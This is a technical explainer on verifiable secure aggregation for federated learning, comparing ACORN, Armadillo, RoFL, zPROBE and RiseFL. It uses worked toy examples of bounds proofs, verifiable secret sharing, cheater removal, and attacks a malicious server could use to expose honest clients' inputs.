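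The inner-product proof doesn't ensure that the two vectors are the same. A cheater with the entry 17 could supply the missing −135 by putting 15 in one vector and −9 in the other, then claiming their product is a square. ACORN prevents this by adding a random number s to the entry in one vector and subtracting it from the matching entry in the other. A real square z² becomes (z + s)(z − s) = z² − s². The false square becomes (15 + s)(−9 − s) = −135 − 24s − s², and the extra −24s makes the proof fail for almost every s.

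### A limit on the overall length

An L2 bound limits the length of the whole vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Under an L2 bound of 1,000, an attacker can submit a vector with a million entries of size 1, or one with a single entry of 1,000 and zeros elsewhere. A limit of 1 on each entry would allow the first vector but not the second.

To prove that the length is at most B, the client finds four whole numbers whose squares make up the difference:

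x₁² + x₂² + … + x_ℓ² + a² + b² + c² + d² = B².

By Lagrange's theorem, four squares are enough for any non-negative whole number. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5. If the limit is 6, the client has to make up 36 − 25 = 11, which is 3² + 1² + 1² + 0². The vector (5, 4) has a squared length of 41, and no squares can bring that down to 36. Getting by with three squares would save just one entry in the whole vector, so Ma and colleagues keep all four. (Bell and colleagues' printed formulas have three constants that differ from those given here and look like slips: 1 − ρ² for ρ − ρ², a minus sign before 1 + (t − 1)², and b for b².)

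*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* has clients scale their updates to a standard length, commit to the original length separately, and prove that the scaled vector is close to the standard length. The proof has to allow some error because rounding the vector's d entries to whole numbers can change its length by up to √d / 2.

### Squares that wrap around

All these proofs use arithmetic modulo q, where every negative number is equivalent to a positive one. If q = 10,007, a cheating client with the entry 17 needs three squares that add up to −135. Modulo q, −135 is equivalent to 9,872, which is 96² + 20² + 16². The equation then holds modulo q, although over the integers its left side is 361 + 9,872 = 10,233 instead of 226.

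The cheater needs large numbers for this. If every number had to be below 50, four squares could add up to at most 4 × 49² = 9,604, which is too small to wrap around. This limit wouldn't affect honest clients, who never need a number above 15.

The limit has to apply to the entry x as well as to the numbers in the equation. Modulo 10,007, the value 5,004 acts as one half, because twice 5,004 is 10,008, which reduces to 1. So if x = 5,004, then 2x − 15 is only −14, and the equation holds with small numbers: 14² + 5² + 2² + 1² = 226.

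Proving one limit by means of another works because the new limit can be very loose. In ACORN, honest numbers for 16-bit entries are at most about 2^16, and wrap-around is impossible as long as all numbers stay below about 2^123. A crude proof is enough to distinguish honest numbers from ones large enough to cause wrap-around, and Gentry, Halevi and Lyubashevsky devised a suitable one. Ma and colleagues describe it as follows.

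1. The client commits to its vector, and also to 128 random masking numbers.
2. A hash of the commitments determines 128 rows of random coefficients, one for each entry of the vector. A coefficient is 0 half the time, and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal chances.
3. For each row, the client multiplies the entries by their coefficients, adds them up, adds a masking number and sends the result.
4. The server checks that all 128 results are small. The client proves with a single inner product that it computed them from the committed numbers.

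Suppose the server accepts results from −20 to 20 and one entry of the vector is 100. Whatever the other entries add to a row's result, changing this entry's coefficient from 0 to 1 or −1 shifts the result by 100. The accepted range is only 40 wide, so it can't contain the result for 0 together with either of the others. The row therefore passes with probability at most one half, and all 128 rows pass with probability at most 2^−128.

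The masking numbers must hide the sums without making large ones look small. If the sums range from −1 to 1 and the masks from −11 to 11, a masked sum of 12 would reveal that the sum was 1. The client therefore starts again with new masks whenever a masked sum falls outside −10 to 10. Every value in that range is equally likely whatever the sum is, so the value the client sends reveals nothing about the sum. With the real parameters, the client needs 2.7 attempts on average and makes them all on its own device.

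The proof is loose because random sums of many entries can be much larger than any one entry, and the masks must be much larger still. With Ma and colleagues' parameters, a client whose numbers are all at most B can prove only that they are below about 3,500 × √m × B, where m is how many numbers there are. The factor is about 7 million for an update with a million entries and three additional numbers for each entry. This bound would be useless as a limit on model updates, because a cheater could submit values millions of times larger than permitted. It is ample for preventing wrap-around, though, since 7 million times 2^16 is only about 2^39.

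Armadillo also uses the loose proof to bound its encryption noise, because the noise is too large for the squares method. The client splits each noise value into a high and a low part, like the digits of a number. It proves the limit on the high part exactly and on the low part loosely, so the looseness multiplies only the limit on the low part, which is small.

In Armadillo, proving the limit on individual entries takes most of the computing time. The 2025 implementation saves some of this time by merging the loose proof with the proof that both sides of the inner product hold the same vector. For an update of length ℓ, one proof of length about 8ℓ replaces two of lengths 8ℓ and 4ℓ. Ma and colleagues say a faster proof for individual entries would help their system further.

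### Checking only some of the entries

*zPROBE* (Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022) saves work by checking a random sample of entries. It also sets its limits differently, by having the server divide the clients into random clusters and use secure aggregation to learn each cluster's average update. The server takes the median of these averages for each parameter, and every client must prove that its entries are close to that median. The limits therefore adapt to each round, but the server sees the averages of smaller groups.

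The client proves for each sampled entry that it is within the limits and that it generated and added the masks correctly, which would take too much computation for every entry. If s of l entries are bad and the server samples q of them, the chance of catching at least one is

p = 1 − C(l − s, q) / C(l, q),

where C(l, q) is the number of ways to choose q entries out of l. For a model with 60,000 parameters of which 1 percent are bad, about 530 checks give a 99.5 percent chance of detection. For one bad entry the formula reduces to q/l, and the same chance requires 59,700 checks, nearly the whole vector.

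Ghodsi and colleagues reply that attackers have a reason to change many entries, since this increases their effect on the model. That reasoning doesn't apply to an attack that needs only one entry, like the enormous constant for "bird", and an attacker who knows that the server samples entries would choose this kind of attack. A random combination of equations doesn't have this weakness, because every entry contributes to it, so one bad entry is almost as likely to change the total as a million bad entries.

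### Measuring the whole vector with random projections

*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* presents RiseFL, which avoids most of the work while still using every entry of an update u. To test the length of u, RiseFL takes its inner product with each of k random vectors whose entries follow a normal distribution. Each inner product is a random number whose typical size is the length of u. The sum of their squares, divided by the squared length of u, follows the chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, whose average is k. The client has to prove that the sum of squares is below a limit, which involves perhaps a thousand numbers instead of a million.

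The client must commit to its update before it learns the random vectors. Otherwise it could choose a huge update at right angles to all of them, and every inner product would be zero. The server can't be free to choose the vectors either, because it could use (1, 0, 0, …) every time and learn something about the size of the client's first entry. Both sides therefore derive the vectors by hashing a random number from the server together with all the clients' public keys.

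The client commits to the k inner products, and the server checks these commitments against the ones for the update. The client then proves that the inner products are small enough not to wrap around when squared, that another set of commitments contains their squares, and that the sum of the squares is below the threshold. The number of slow group operations for the proof grows with d / log d rather than d, where d is the number of parameters, although the client still has to commit to every entry of the update.

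The saving makes the limit slightly imprecise. The threshold must be high enough that an honest client fails by chance no more than once in 2^128 rounds. With 1,000 random vectors, the threshold is about 1.7 times the average sum for an update exactly at the limit. An update 1.2 times as long as permitted will very likely pass, while one 1.4 times as long will almost certainly fail. An attacker who picks the best length can expect to do 1.24 times the damage that a strict check would allow. This factor falls to 1.13 with 3,000 vectors and 1.08 with 9,000. An operator could compensate by lowering the limit, but would then exclude some honest clients with large updates.

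This test catches a single huge entry, because the entry makes every inner product large. But it limits only the vector's overall length, so it can't replace a limit on individual entries in applications that need one, such as vote counting. If the server publishes a reference update v and each client commits to u − v, where u is the client's update, the same test shows that u lies within a given distance of v. A variant requires u to point in roughly the same direction as v.

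## Who cheated, and can the round be saved?

In ACORN-detect, as Bell and colleagues designed it, any failed check ends the round, even when the server knows who sent the bad proof.

### How one client can stop the training

A client can easily stop a round by sending a random number instead of its answer in the key check. If a few dozen hospitals train a model together and all of them take part in every round, one malicious hospital can keep the model from ever changing by doing this each time.

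When the clients are phones, the server draws a new random group for each round, so an attacker needs more devices. If a round has 500 clients and 1 device in 1,000 is malicious, about 61 percent of rounds contain no malicious client. That share falls to about 1 round in 150 if 1 device in 100 is malicious, and to less than 1 round in 100 billion if 1 device in 20 is.

Banning cheaters after a failed round helps only if the server can identify them, and even then each cheater can spoil one round before being banned. If 1,000 of 100,000 phones are malicious and cheat one at a time, they can spoil 1,000 rounds.

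The server could save some rounds with the tools it already has. Clients send the proofs about their vectors with the vectors, before the server unmasks anything, so the server could treat a client whose proof fails as a dropout. But a client that sends a bad proof may also have handed out shares of a false key, in which case the server would remove the wrong masks. If the key check fails, the server can't find the culprit by asking everyone to open their key commitments, because that would reveal the keys that unmask their vectors.

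To save the round, the server needs evidence that a particular client cheated. It must also be able to remove that client's contribution, even if the client lied about its secrets.

### Feldman's checkable shares

With ordinary secret sharing, someone who receives a share can't tell whether it fits the others. Verifiable secret sharing adds a public check. In Feldman's scheme, the owner of the secret publishes g raised to each coefficient of the polynomial that produces the shares.

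In the earlier example, the owner of the secret 7 used the line 7 + 3x to split it into the shares 10, 2 and 5. In the toy group with g = 2, the owner publishes 2^7 = 13 and 2^3 = 8. The share at x = j is 7 + 3j, so anyone can compute g raised to that share as 13 × 8^j without knowing the share.

| Holder | Correct share | 13 × 8^j (mod 23) | 2 raised to the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
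| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

If the owner gives the third holder a 6, the holder computes 2^6 = 18 instead of 9 and knows the share is false. If the holder received a correct 5 but reports a 6 when the server rebuilds the secret, the server makes the same comparison and discards the report. The check works even when the server receives just enough shares to rebuild the secret, with no extras for error correction.

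The published powers hide the secret only if nobody can guess it, which is true of a random seed.

### How ACORN-robust compares neighbours

ACORN-robust, the version of ACORN that removes cheaters, checks the masks for evidence of cheating. Two neighbours are supposed to use the same mask, so Bell and colleagues have both commit to it. If the commitments differ, at least one neighbour is lying.

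The seeds for these masks come from a different procedure than in the basic protocol. Ma and colleagues, who describe ACORN-robust in order to compare it with Armadillo, explain that each neighbour contributes a random part. If client i picks s_ij and client j picks s_ji, their pairwise seed is

p_ij = s_ij + s_ji.

Each client sends its encrypted part to the neighbour and a commitment to that part, g^(s_ij), to the server. In the toy example, clients 2 and 3 could get their shared seed of 5 from the parts 7 and 9, since 7 + 9 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. The server receives 2^7 = 13 and 2^9 = 6, both modulo 23. Their product is 78, which is 9 modulo 23 and equals 2^5, so the server has a commitment to the seed without knowing the seed.

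Every client also splits each of its seed parts among its neighbours and sends the server the Feldman commitments. The server first checks that these commitments belong to the seed part the client committed to, and disqualifies the client if they don't. It then computes g raised to each share and forwards the result to the neighbour holding that share, who checks it against the share. With 1,000 clients and 40 neighbours each, every client splits 40 seed parts into 40 shares, so the server must compute 1.6 million of these values. It can't easily merge them into one check, because it must identify which client failed.

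After this preparation, each client expands its seeds into masks and commits to every mask. Neighbours who follow the protocol arrive at identical commitments. (A fresh random blinding value would make two commitments to the same mask look different, so neighbours have to leave the blinding out or derive it from the seed they share.)

Suppose client 3 again subtracts 2 instead of 5. To keep the example small, we treat the seeds as the masks and leave out the self masks. Client 2 commits to the mask it shares with client 3 as 2^5 = 9 modulo 23. If client 3 commits to the mask it really used, it sends 2^2 = 4, which doesn't match. If it sends 9 to match client 2, the server can still detect the wrong mask, because multiplying a client's mask commitments gives a commitment to its key. Client 3 should subtract both of its masks, 8 and 5, so the server multiplies 2^8 = 3 by 2^5 = 9 to get 4 modulo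 23, then inverts it to get 6. This is 2^9, a commitment to the correct key, 9. With that key, the masked value 4 implies an input of 6, which fails the bounds proof.

When two commitments differ, the server has to find out which neighbour lied. It can rebuild the seed from the shares, expand it and check whose commitment matches the result. This exposes the mask between clients 2 and 3, but the server needs that mask anyway to remove client 3 from the sum. Client 2's other masks still protect its vector.

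To complete the removal, the server collects client 3's self mask and the masks client 3 has in common with all its neighbours. The server can then read client 3's vector. A dishonest server could accuse an honest client and read its vector in the same way, so Bell and colleagues prove privacy only against a semi-honest server.

### When both neighbours cheat

Comparing commitments works if at least one of the two neighbours is honest. If clients 2 and 3 are both malicious, they can both commit to a mask of 2 although the seed they shared out gives 5. Their commitments and masks match, so the sum is correct while both clients remain in it.

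The sum becomes wrong when client 3 drops out or the server removes it for another offence. Client 2 has used the false mask, so its key is −4 + 2 = −2, or 9 modulo 11, and its masked value is 2 + 9 = 11, or 0 modulo 11. The server subtracts the mask 8 from client 1's masked value and the mask 5 from client 2's. It gets 2 − 8 + 0 − 5 = −11, or 0 modulo 11, but the inputs of clients 1 and 2 add up to 3.

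The server can detect the lie because it has rebuilt the seed, and client 2's commitment doesn't match it. It has to remove client 2 as well, which means collecting client 2's masks with its other neighbours. If one of those neighbours is another accomplice with a false mask, the server has to remove that client too. Each removal can expose another cheater and requires another exchange with the clients.

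If attackers knew the graph of neighbours in advance, they could prepare a long chain of such pairs, and fifty malicious clients could force dozens of extra rounds. Bell and colleagues therefore require clients to commit to their parts of the shared randomness before they know who their neighbours will be. A client can still prepare a false part for, say, its seventh neighbour, but it doesn't know whether that neighbour will be an accomplice. If 5 percent of the clients are malicious, the neighbour is honest 19 times out of 20, and the server learns of the false part straight away.

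A simplified count suggests why the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. A chain of two false parts stays hidden only if both land on accomplices, which has a 1 in 400 chance. For a chain of four, the chance is 1 in 160,000. Among 1,000 clients, a few chains of two are likely but a chain of four is not. With 20 times as many clients, the longest likely chain would be only one link longer.

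The number of rounds depends on chance and on the share of malicious clients. Ma and colleagues calculate that 9 to 13 rounds are usually enough for 500 to 2,000 clients, while Armadillo always takes three.

ACORN-robust guarantees an honest server a valid sum if the share of cheating clients stays below a chosen limit α and no more than (δ − α)n other clients drop out, where n is the number of clients and δ is the total share of missing clients the protocol can handle. Removed cheaters count toward δ, just like clients that lose their connection. With 1,000 clients, δ = 10 percent and α = 5 percent, the protocol can handle fewer than 50 cheaters and up to 50 other dropouts.

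### Armadillo: one key per client

Most of the work in ACORN-robust goes into removing masks that a cheater has in common with other clients. Armadillo avoids this because each client hides its vector with its own key. To remove a client, the server leaves that client's encrypted vector out of the sum of vectors, and the committee of decryptors leaves the client's key out of the sum of keys. The server never learns the removed client's key, so it can't read that client's vector.

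The decryptors are clients drawn at random from the whole population before the round. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) had already used such a committee, but its protocol doesn't guarantee a result when clients cheat.

Armadillo encrypts a vector x as

y = A s + e + Δx (mod q).

A is a public table of random numbers, s is the client's secret key, e is a list of small random errors, and Δ is a large number that scales the input so the errors don't obscure it. The key has 256 numbers even if the vector has 16,000. Adding ciphertexts also adds their keys, errors and inputs, so someone who knows only the sum of the keys can decrypt only the sum of the inputs.

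A version with one number per key shows the arithmetic. It uses A = 137, Δ = 100 and q = 1,000, which are much too small to be secure.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Total (mod 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key s | 412 | 268 | 905 | 585 |
| 137 × s (mod 1,000) | 444 | 716 | 985 | 145 |
| Error e | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 × input | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 |
| Ciphertext y (mod 1,000) | 546 | 915 | 288 | 749 |

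The server adds the ciphertexts to get 749. If the decryptors give it the total key of 585, it computes 137 × 585, which is 145 modulo 1,000, and subtracts that from 749 to get 604. Rounding to the nearest hundred removes the errors and leaves 600, so the inputs add up to 6.

Another reason the errors have to be small is that a client could use a large one to change the sum. If client 3 used an error of 103 instead of 3, the server would get 704 and read the sum as 7, just as if client 3 had used an input of 4. A limit on inputs therefore works only if there is also a limit on errors, and each client has to prove that its input and its error are within those limits.

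### Three rounds

The protocol runs as follows.

1. Each client sends the server its ciphertext and splits its key into one share per decryptor. It commits to its key, its input and every share. It then proves that it formed the ciphertext correctly, that its input and errors are within bounds, and that the shares belong to the committed key. Finally, it encrypts each share for the decryptor who is to receive it and sends these through the server. The server drops every client whose proofs fail.
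2. The server forwards the remaining clients' encrypted shares to the decryptors, together with the matching commitments. Each decryptor checks its shares against the commitments and complains to the server about any that don't fit.
3. The server examines the complaints and tells all the decryptors which clients to leave out. Each decryptor adds up its shares from the remaining clients and sends back the total. The server uses these totals to rebuild the sum of the keys and decrypts the sum of the vectors.

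Only the first round involves all the clients. Ma and colleagues point out that a client that disappears after sending its message doesn't affect the later steps, and that if one decryptor disappears, the others can carry on.

Armadillo uses packed secret sharing, which hides all 256 of the key's numbers in one polynomial. The polynomial takes these numbers as its values at 0, −1, −2 and so on down to −255, and decryptor j receives its value at j. Each decryptor therefore gets one number from each client, rather than the 256 it would get if the key's numbers were shared separately, and sends a single number back. However, the polynomial needs a higher degree, so the server needs more shares to rebuild the key total.

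### Testing whether the shares lie on one polynomial

In the first round, the client must prove that its committed shares fit its committed key. Ma and colleagues use a test called SCRAPE, which Cascudo and David devised for another protocol.

If the shares lie on a straight line, their values at 1, 2 and 3 change by equal steps, so the first minus twice the second plus the third must be zero. The shares 10, 2 and 5 pass this test because 10 − 4 + 5 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11. If the third share is 6, the result is 1 and the test fails.

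The secret is the line's value at 0, so the client can treat it as one more share. With the secret 7, a second equation gives 7 − 20 + 2 = −11, which is also 0 modulo 11. If both equations hold, all four values lie on one line. The test multiplies each equation by a random number and adds the results. If either equation is wrong, the total is still zero with a chance of 1 in 11, or below 2^−250 in a group of the size used in practice.

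For a polynomial of degree d and n values ρ_i at the points i, the test computes

w_1 ρ_1 + w_2 ρ_2 + … + w_n ρ_n, where w_i = m(i) / ∏_{j≠i} (i − j),

and m is a random polynomial of degree at most n − d − 2. The result is always zero if the values lie on a polynomial of degree d or less. For the three shares on a line, m is a constant and the weights are multiples of 1, −2 and 1. Armadillo's standard setting has 512 shares, 256 key numbers and degree 331, so the test combines 436 equations into one.

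The server can't run the test itself because it has only commitments. The client computes the weights by hashing its commitments and then proves that the weighted sum of the committed values is zero. This is a linear statement, so the client can prove it with a short Bulletproof.

### Why every share commitment needs its own weight

The client commits to each share separately, so each decryptor can check its own. Decryptor j's commitment has the form K_j^ρ × H^r, with a different public element K_j for each decryptor. But the server needs a single commitment to all the shares for the proof. Simply multiplying the separate commitments would let a client cancel its errors at a decryptor that never checks, as described earlier.

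Suppose a client has encrypted its vector with the key 7, whose correct shares are 10, 2 and 5. It adds 4 to the first two shares, which gives 3 and 6 modulo 11. These lie on the line 0 + 3x, so they are valid shares of the key 0. Leaving out the blinding, the client sends the commitments

- for decryptor 1: K₁^3
- for decryptor 2: K₂^6
- for decryptor 3: K₃^5 × K₁^(−4) × K₂^(−4).

The extra factors in the last commitment cancel the client's changes. The product is K₁^10 × K₂^2 × K₃^5, a commitment to the correct shares, so the proof succeeds. Decryptors 1 and 2 receive the shares 3 and 6, which match their commitments. Decryptor 3 could discover the fraud, but it is offline or works with the client. The server then rebuilds the key as 0 instead of 7, so the decrypted sum is meaningless.

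Error correction can't repair this kind of cheating. With 512 decryptors, a malicious client could shift the shares of 511 and hide all the changes in the commitment for the last one. The 511 shares would then be consistent with each other but give the wrong key.

Raising each commitment to its own random power exposes the fraud. With the powers 1, 2 and 3, the false commitments give exponents of 3 − 12 for K₁, 12 − 12 for K₂ and 15 for K₃, which are 2, 0 and 4 modulo 11. The proof then divides each exponent by the matching power. The correct commitments would give 10, 2 and 5, but the false ones give 2, 0 and 5, which fail the SCRAPE test because 2 − 0 + 5 is 7, not 0.

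### When the decryptors disagree

The proof covers only the shares a client committed to, so the client can still encrypt a different number for a decryptor. The decryptor will notice the mismatch.

In the earlier example from Ma and colleagues, client 3 sent a valid share to decryptor 1 and an invalid one to decryptor 2. The full version of the example also has a malicious third decryptor, which can count any clients it likes, for example client 3 alone. With the same lines as before (1 + x, 2 + 2x and 3 − x), the decryptors get these totals:

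| Decryptor | Clients it counts | Total of the shares (mod 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| 3 (malicious) | 3 | 0 |

The server rebuilds a key sum of 7, 1 or 5, depending on which two totals it uses. None of these is the correct sum, whether client 3's key is included or left out.

The honest decryptors could vote on a common set, but such agreement protocols can take many rounds. Armadillo lets the server decide, since the robustness guarantee already assumes an honest server. The server then only needs a way to judge complaints, because if decryptor 2 complains about client 3, either of them could be lying.

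### Complaints that the server can verify

The server relayed the encrypted share to the decryptor, so it still has a copy. A decryptor that complains can therefore show the server how to decrypt that one message, and the server can then check for itself whether the share matches the commitment.

Armadillo encrypts the shares with a scheme called TDH2, which works much like Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Suppose powers are computed modulo 23, and decryptor 2 has the private key 4 and the public key 2^4 = 16. Client 3 picks the random number 5, computes 16^5 = 6, and sends u = 2^5 = 9 along with its message. Decryptor 2 gets the same 6 by computing 9^4. Client 3 should encrypt the share 1 but encrypts 4 instead. A real system would hide the share with a hash of the 6, but in this example client 3 just adds the 6 and sends 4 + 6 = 10.

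Decryptor 2 subtracts 6 and finds that the 4 doesn't fit the commitment, which contains a 1. Its complaint reveals the number K = 6. The server subtracts it from 10, gets the same 4 and the same mismatch, and removes client 3. (The message also contains the commitment's blinding value, which the server needs for the comparison.)

A malicious decryptor might try to frame an honest client by revealing a false K, which would make a correct share look wrong. The complaint therefore includes a proof that K is u raised to the decryptor's private key. It consists of two Schnorr proofs, one for the public key P and one for K, which share the one-time mask m, the challenge c and the answer t. The server checks that

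g^t = P^c × g^m and u^t = K^c × u^m.

With the mask 5 and the challenge 3, decryptor 2 answers 3 × 4 + 5 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. Both equations hold because 2^6 and 16^3 × 9 are both 18 modulo 23, and 9^6 and 6^3 × 8 are both 3. If K were false, the two equations would need different answers, unless the challenge happened to be a lucky one. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the complaint fits in one message.

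Every ciphertext comes with evidence that anyone can check to see whether the sender formed it correctly. If client 3 sends a malformed ciphertext, the check fails, and the decryptor needs no further proof that client 3 cheated.

A client can also send an invalid share to a decryptor that won't complain, but this gains the client little. An accomplice among the decryptors can report a false total whatever share it receives, and an offline decryptor reports no total.

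When every client is honest, a decryptor can verify a thousand shares with one combined check. It multiplies each client's share and blinding value by a random 128-bit number chosen for that client, then checks the totals against the product of the commitments, each raised to its client's number. If the check fails, the decryptor can split the clients into smaller groups and test each group until it finds the cheaters. The server can check the clients' proofs in the same way. The implementation by Ma and colleagues instead checks clients one by one after a failure.

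### Correcting false totals

After the server removes client 3, the honest decryptors add up the shares of clients 1 and 2. Decryptor 1 reports 2 + 4 = 6 and decryptor 2 reports 3 + 6 = 9. Decryptor 3 should report 4 + 8 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11, but it can still send 0.

With only three decryptors, the server can't identify which total is false. A fourth, honest decryptor would report 5 + 10 = 15, or 4 modulo 11. The totals 6, 9 and 4 would lie on the line 3 + 3x, and no other line would pass through three of the four reported points. The server could then recover the key total of 3 and ignore decryptor 3.

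The limit is the same as for correcting false shares. For C decryptors, b false totals, m missing ones and a polynomial of degree d, it is

2b + m < C − d.

In the standard setting, the right side is 512 − 331 = 181, so the server could, for example, correct 50 false totals with 80 others missing. To protect privacy, Armadillo's conditions also allow at most 75 malicious decryptors. These decryptors may see shares of every honest client's key, and a larger group might learn something about the keys.

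The committee is a random sample, so its share of malicious members could be higher than the population's. If at most 5 percent of all clients are malicious and at most 5 percent drop out, a committee of 512 would have at most about 26 malicious members and 26 dropouts on average. Ma and colleagues calculate that the chance of drawing a committee that breaks the limits is about 2^−52. If 10 percent are malicious and 10 percent drop out, they need a committee of 832 for a similar guarantee. If a third of the committee is malicious, no size is enough, because the two limits cannot both be met.

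Malicious clients outside the committee can't distort the sum by their number alone, because each has to pass its own proofs, but too many of them can stop the round. A decryptor refuses to continue if the server forwards shares from too few clients, since a sum over a small group would reveal too much about its members. With 1,000 clients and allowances of 5 percent for cheaters and 5 percent for dropouts, the minimum is 900, so the round fails if the server drops more than 100 clients for going offline or failing their proofs.

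## Can the checks be turned against honest clients?

ACORN-robust and Armadillo both rely on the server to decide who cheated. In both protocols, a malicious server could abuse this role to uncover an honest client's input.

### Accusing an honest client

In ACORN-robust, the server collects all of an accused client's masks, so a false accusation is enough to expose an honest client's input.

Suppose client 1 is honest and has input 1, pairwise masks 4 and 8, and self mask 6. Its masked value is 1 + 4 + 8 + 6 = 19, or 8 modulo 11. The server tells clients 2 and 3 that client 1 cheated, and they send the server their shares of client 1's secrets. The server rebuilds the masks and computes 8 − 4 − 8 − 6 = −10, or 1 modulo 11, which is client 1's input. Clients 2 and 3 can't tell that the accusation is false, because client 1 sent its commitments and proofs only to the server.

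Bell and colleagues think they could extend ACORN-robust to withstand a malicious server, but leave this for future work. Armadillo suggests that the server should have to prove each accusation before the neighbours release their shares, and notes that this takes more communication.

How much data a client's neighbours need to check an accusation against it depends on the offence. If the client committed to a false mask, they need only the commitment and the rebuilt seed, which they can expand themselves. If the proof about its masked vector fails, they need the whole masked vector. With 1,000 clients and 2^18 entries, a masked vector is about a megabyte, so 40 neighbours would have to download about 40 megabytes in total for one accusation. Clients would also have to sign their messages. Otherwise, the server could damage an honest client's proof and then show everyone that it fails.

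A server can exploit a false alarm even in protocols that simply abandon the round, such as RoFL and ACORN-detect. Suppose the server computes the sum 6, pretends that a check failed and repeats the round without client 3. If clients 1 and 2 send the same inputs again, the new sum is 3, and the difference is client 3's input. Clients can refuse to submit an update twice, but an update recomputed from the same model and data may be nearly the same.

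### Complaints that decrypt the wrong message

In Armadillo, a decryptor that complains about a bad share reveals how to decrypt one message, and an attacker can try to make that message an honest client's.

In the toy group, suppose client 1 must send the share 3 to decryptor 2, which has the private key 4 and the public key 16. Client 1 picks the random number 7, computes 16^7 = 18, and sends u = 2^7 = 13 together with 3 + 18 = 21.

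Client 3 gets a copy of this message from someone who can see the server's traffic. It submits the copy as its own encrypted share, along with a commitment to the share 1. Decryptor 2 computes 13^4 = 18 and subtracts it from 21. The result, 3, doesn't match client 3's commitment, so decryptor 2 complains and reveals the 18. The server rightly removes client 3, but anyone who has the 18 can now read client 1's share.

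If client 3 copies all of client 1's encrypted shares, it can provoke a complaint from every honest decryptor. In the standard setting, 332 of the 512 shares are enough to rebuild client 1's key and decrypt its vector. In cryptography, a decryption oracle is a party that an attacker can trick into decrypting messages.

Armadillo prevents this by binding each ciphertext to a label that names the round, the sender and the decryptor. The public check that a ciphertext is well formed also covers the label. Client 1's ciphertext fails this check when client 3 submits it, so decryptor 2 can report it as malformed without decrypting it. To attach its own label, client 3 would need the random number 7, which only client 1 knows. Changing the 21 to a 22 doesn't work either, because the check also covers the encrypted share.

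The labels work only if no two rounds have the same number. If a server restarts a round under the old number and gives client 1's place to a malicious client, that client can resubmit client 1's old messages with a valid label. Every retry therefore needs a new number, and so does every other training process that uses the same decryptors.

A malicious server can get around the labels by forwarding client 1's genuine ciphertext to decryptor 2 with a commitment to some other share. The label is correct but the share doesn't match the commitment, so decryptor 2's complaint reveals the 18. Armadillo acknowledges this and proves privacy only against a semi-honest server. Clients could probably prevent this attack by including the commitment in the label, since a swapped commitment would then make the ciphertext invalid. But the privacy proof also relies on the server following the protocol in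 other ways, such as sending all decryptors the same list of removed clients.

Protocols with two servers have a related problem, which *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) calls blame shifting. In Elsa, an earlier protocol, the two servers check clients' inputs together. If a check fails, an honest server can't tell whether the client sent bad data or the other server lied about the result. In TAPAS, before aggregation starts, the parties sign what they have received, so anyone who later makes the protocol halt can be identified.

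### Why the usual privacy proof breaks down

RoFL and ACORN-detect, unlike ACORN-robust and Armadillo, claim to protect privacy even against a malicious server. Armadillo disputes that claim with an argument about how cryptographers prove privacy.

A privacy proof usually describes a simulator, a hypothetical program that is given only the sum of the honest inputs and must produce messages the attacker can't tell from real ones.

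A malicious server makes simulation harder because it can decide which clients count as survivors after it has seen their masked vectors. The simulator therefore has to send the masked vectors before it is given the total they should add up to. Earlier proofs solve this by treating the mask generator as a programmable random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs the simulator can choose when they are first requested.

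For example, the simulator sends the random masked values 7 and 4 for clients 1 and 2. The server then counts both clients, and the simulator learns that their inputs add up to 3. The masked values add up to 11, which is 0 modulo 11, so the self masks must add up to −3, which is 8 modulo 11. The simulator chooses 5 and 3 as the generator's outputs for the two self seeds. When the server expands the seeds and subtracts the masks, it gets 3, as it would in a real round.

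Input validation interferes with the last step. Each client now commits to its key when it sends its masked vector, so the simulator must also commit to keys before it knows that they must add up to 8. If the committed keys add up to 2, the simulator would have to change them afterwards, which a binding commitment prevents. Armadillo concludes that neither RoFL nor ACORN-detect can use the standard proof, and says that neither gives a formal proof of its claim.

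This is an objection to a method of proof. It doesn't give a malicious server a way to read anyone's input, and Armadillo says that it doesn't rule out secure protocols of this kind. Armadillo also says that the objection doesn't apply if the simulator can open its commitments to more than one value. A proof may give the simulator this ability even if no real participant has it. With Pedersen commitments, the simulator needs only to know the exponent that relates g and h.

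The exception could help ACORN-detect, which uses Pedersen commitments, but not RoFL, which uses ElGamal commitments, because an ElGamal commitment has only one opening, whatever the simulator knows.

Bell and colleagues claim a formal proof for ACORN-detect in the full version of their paper. According to their outline, the case of a malicious server has little to do with input validation, so they follow the proof for the sparse-graph protocol and rely on the zero-knowledge property for the added checks. That property lets the simulator fake a proof about a key it doesn't know. But the commitments must still match the key total that the server rebuilds later, and the outline doesn't cover how the simulator achieves this.

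The flaw in the published key check is a more concrete reason for doubt. It lets the server test guesses about a single client's input, and a simulator given only the sum couldn't produce answers that pass this test for the right guess and fail it for the wrong ones.

Secret-sharing the whole vector avoids the clash because nobody has to expand a short seed into a mask. Armadillo mentions this option but rejects it because the decryptors would have to receive far more data. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou state a theorem for TAPAS that combines input validation with privacy against a malicious server, and their proof uses a programmable random oracle. So the two goals seem compatible, at least with a second server that doesn't collude with the first.

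### Different models for different clients

Even a perfect proof about the aggregation wouldn't cover what the server does beforehand. Bell and colleagues assume that the server sends every client the same model, but they cite an attack by Pasquini and colleagues in which a malicious server sends specially made models to particular clients to extract their inputs.

For example, the server could send client 1 the real model and everyone else a model that always produces an update of zero. Such a model is easy to build from ReLU units, a common component of neural networks that outputs zero for any negative input. Adding a large negative constant to each unit's input keeps its output at zero, so small changes to the weights before it have no effect and training leaves those weights unchanged. The sum of all clients' updates for these weights is then just client 1's update. Every commitment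 and proof is valid, because zero is a permitted input and the clients did compute it.

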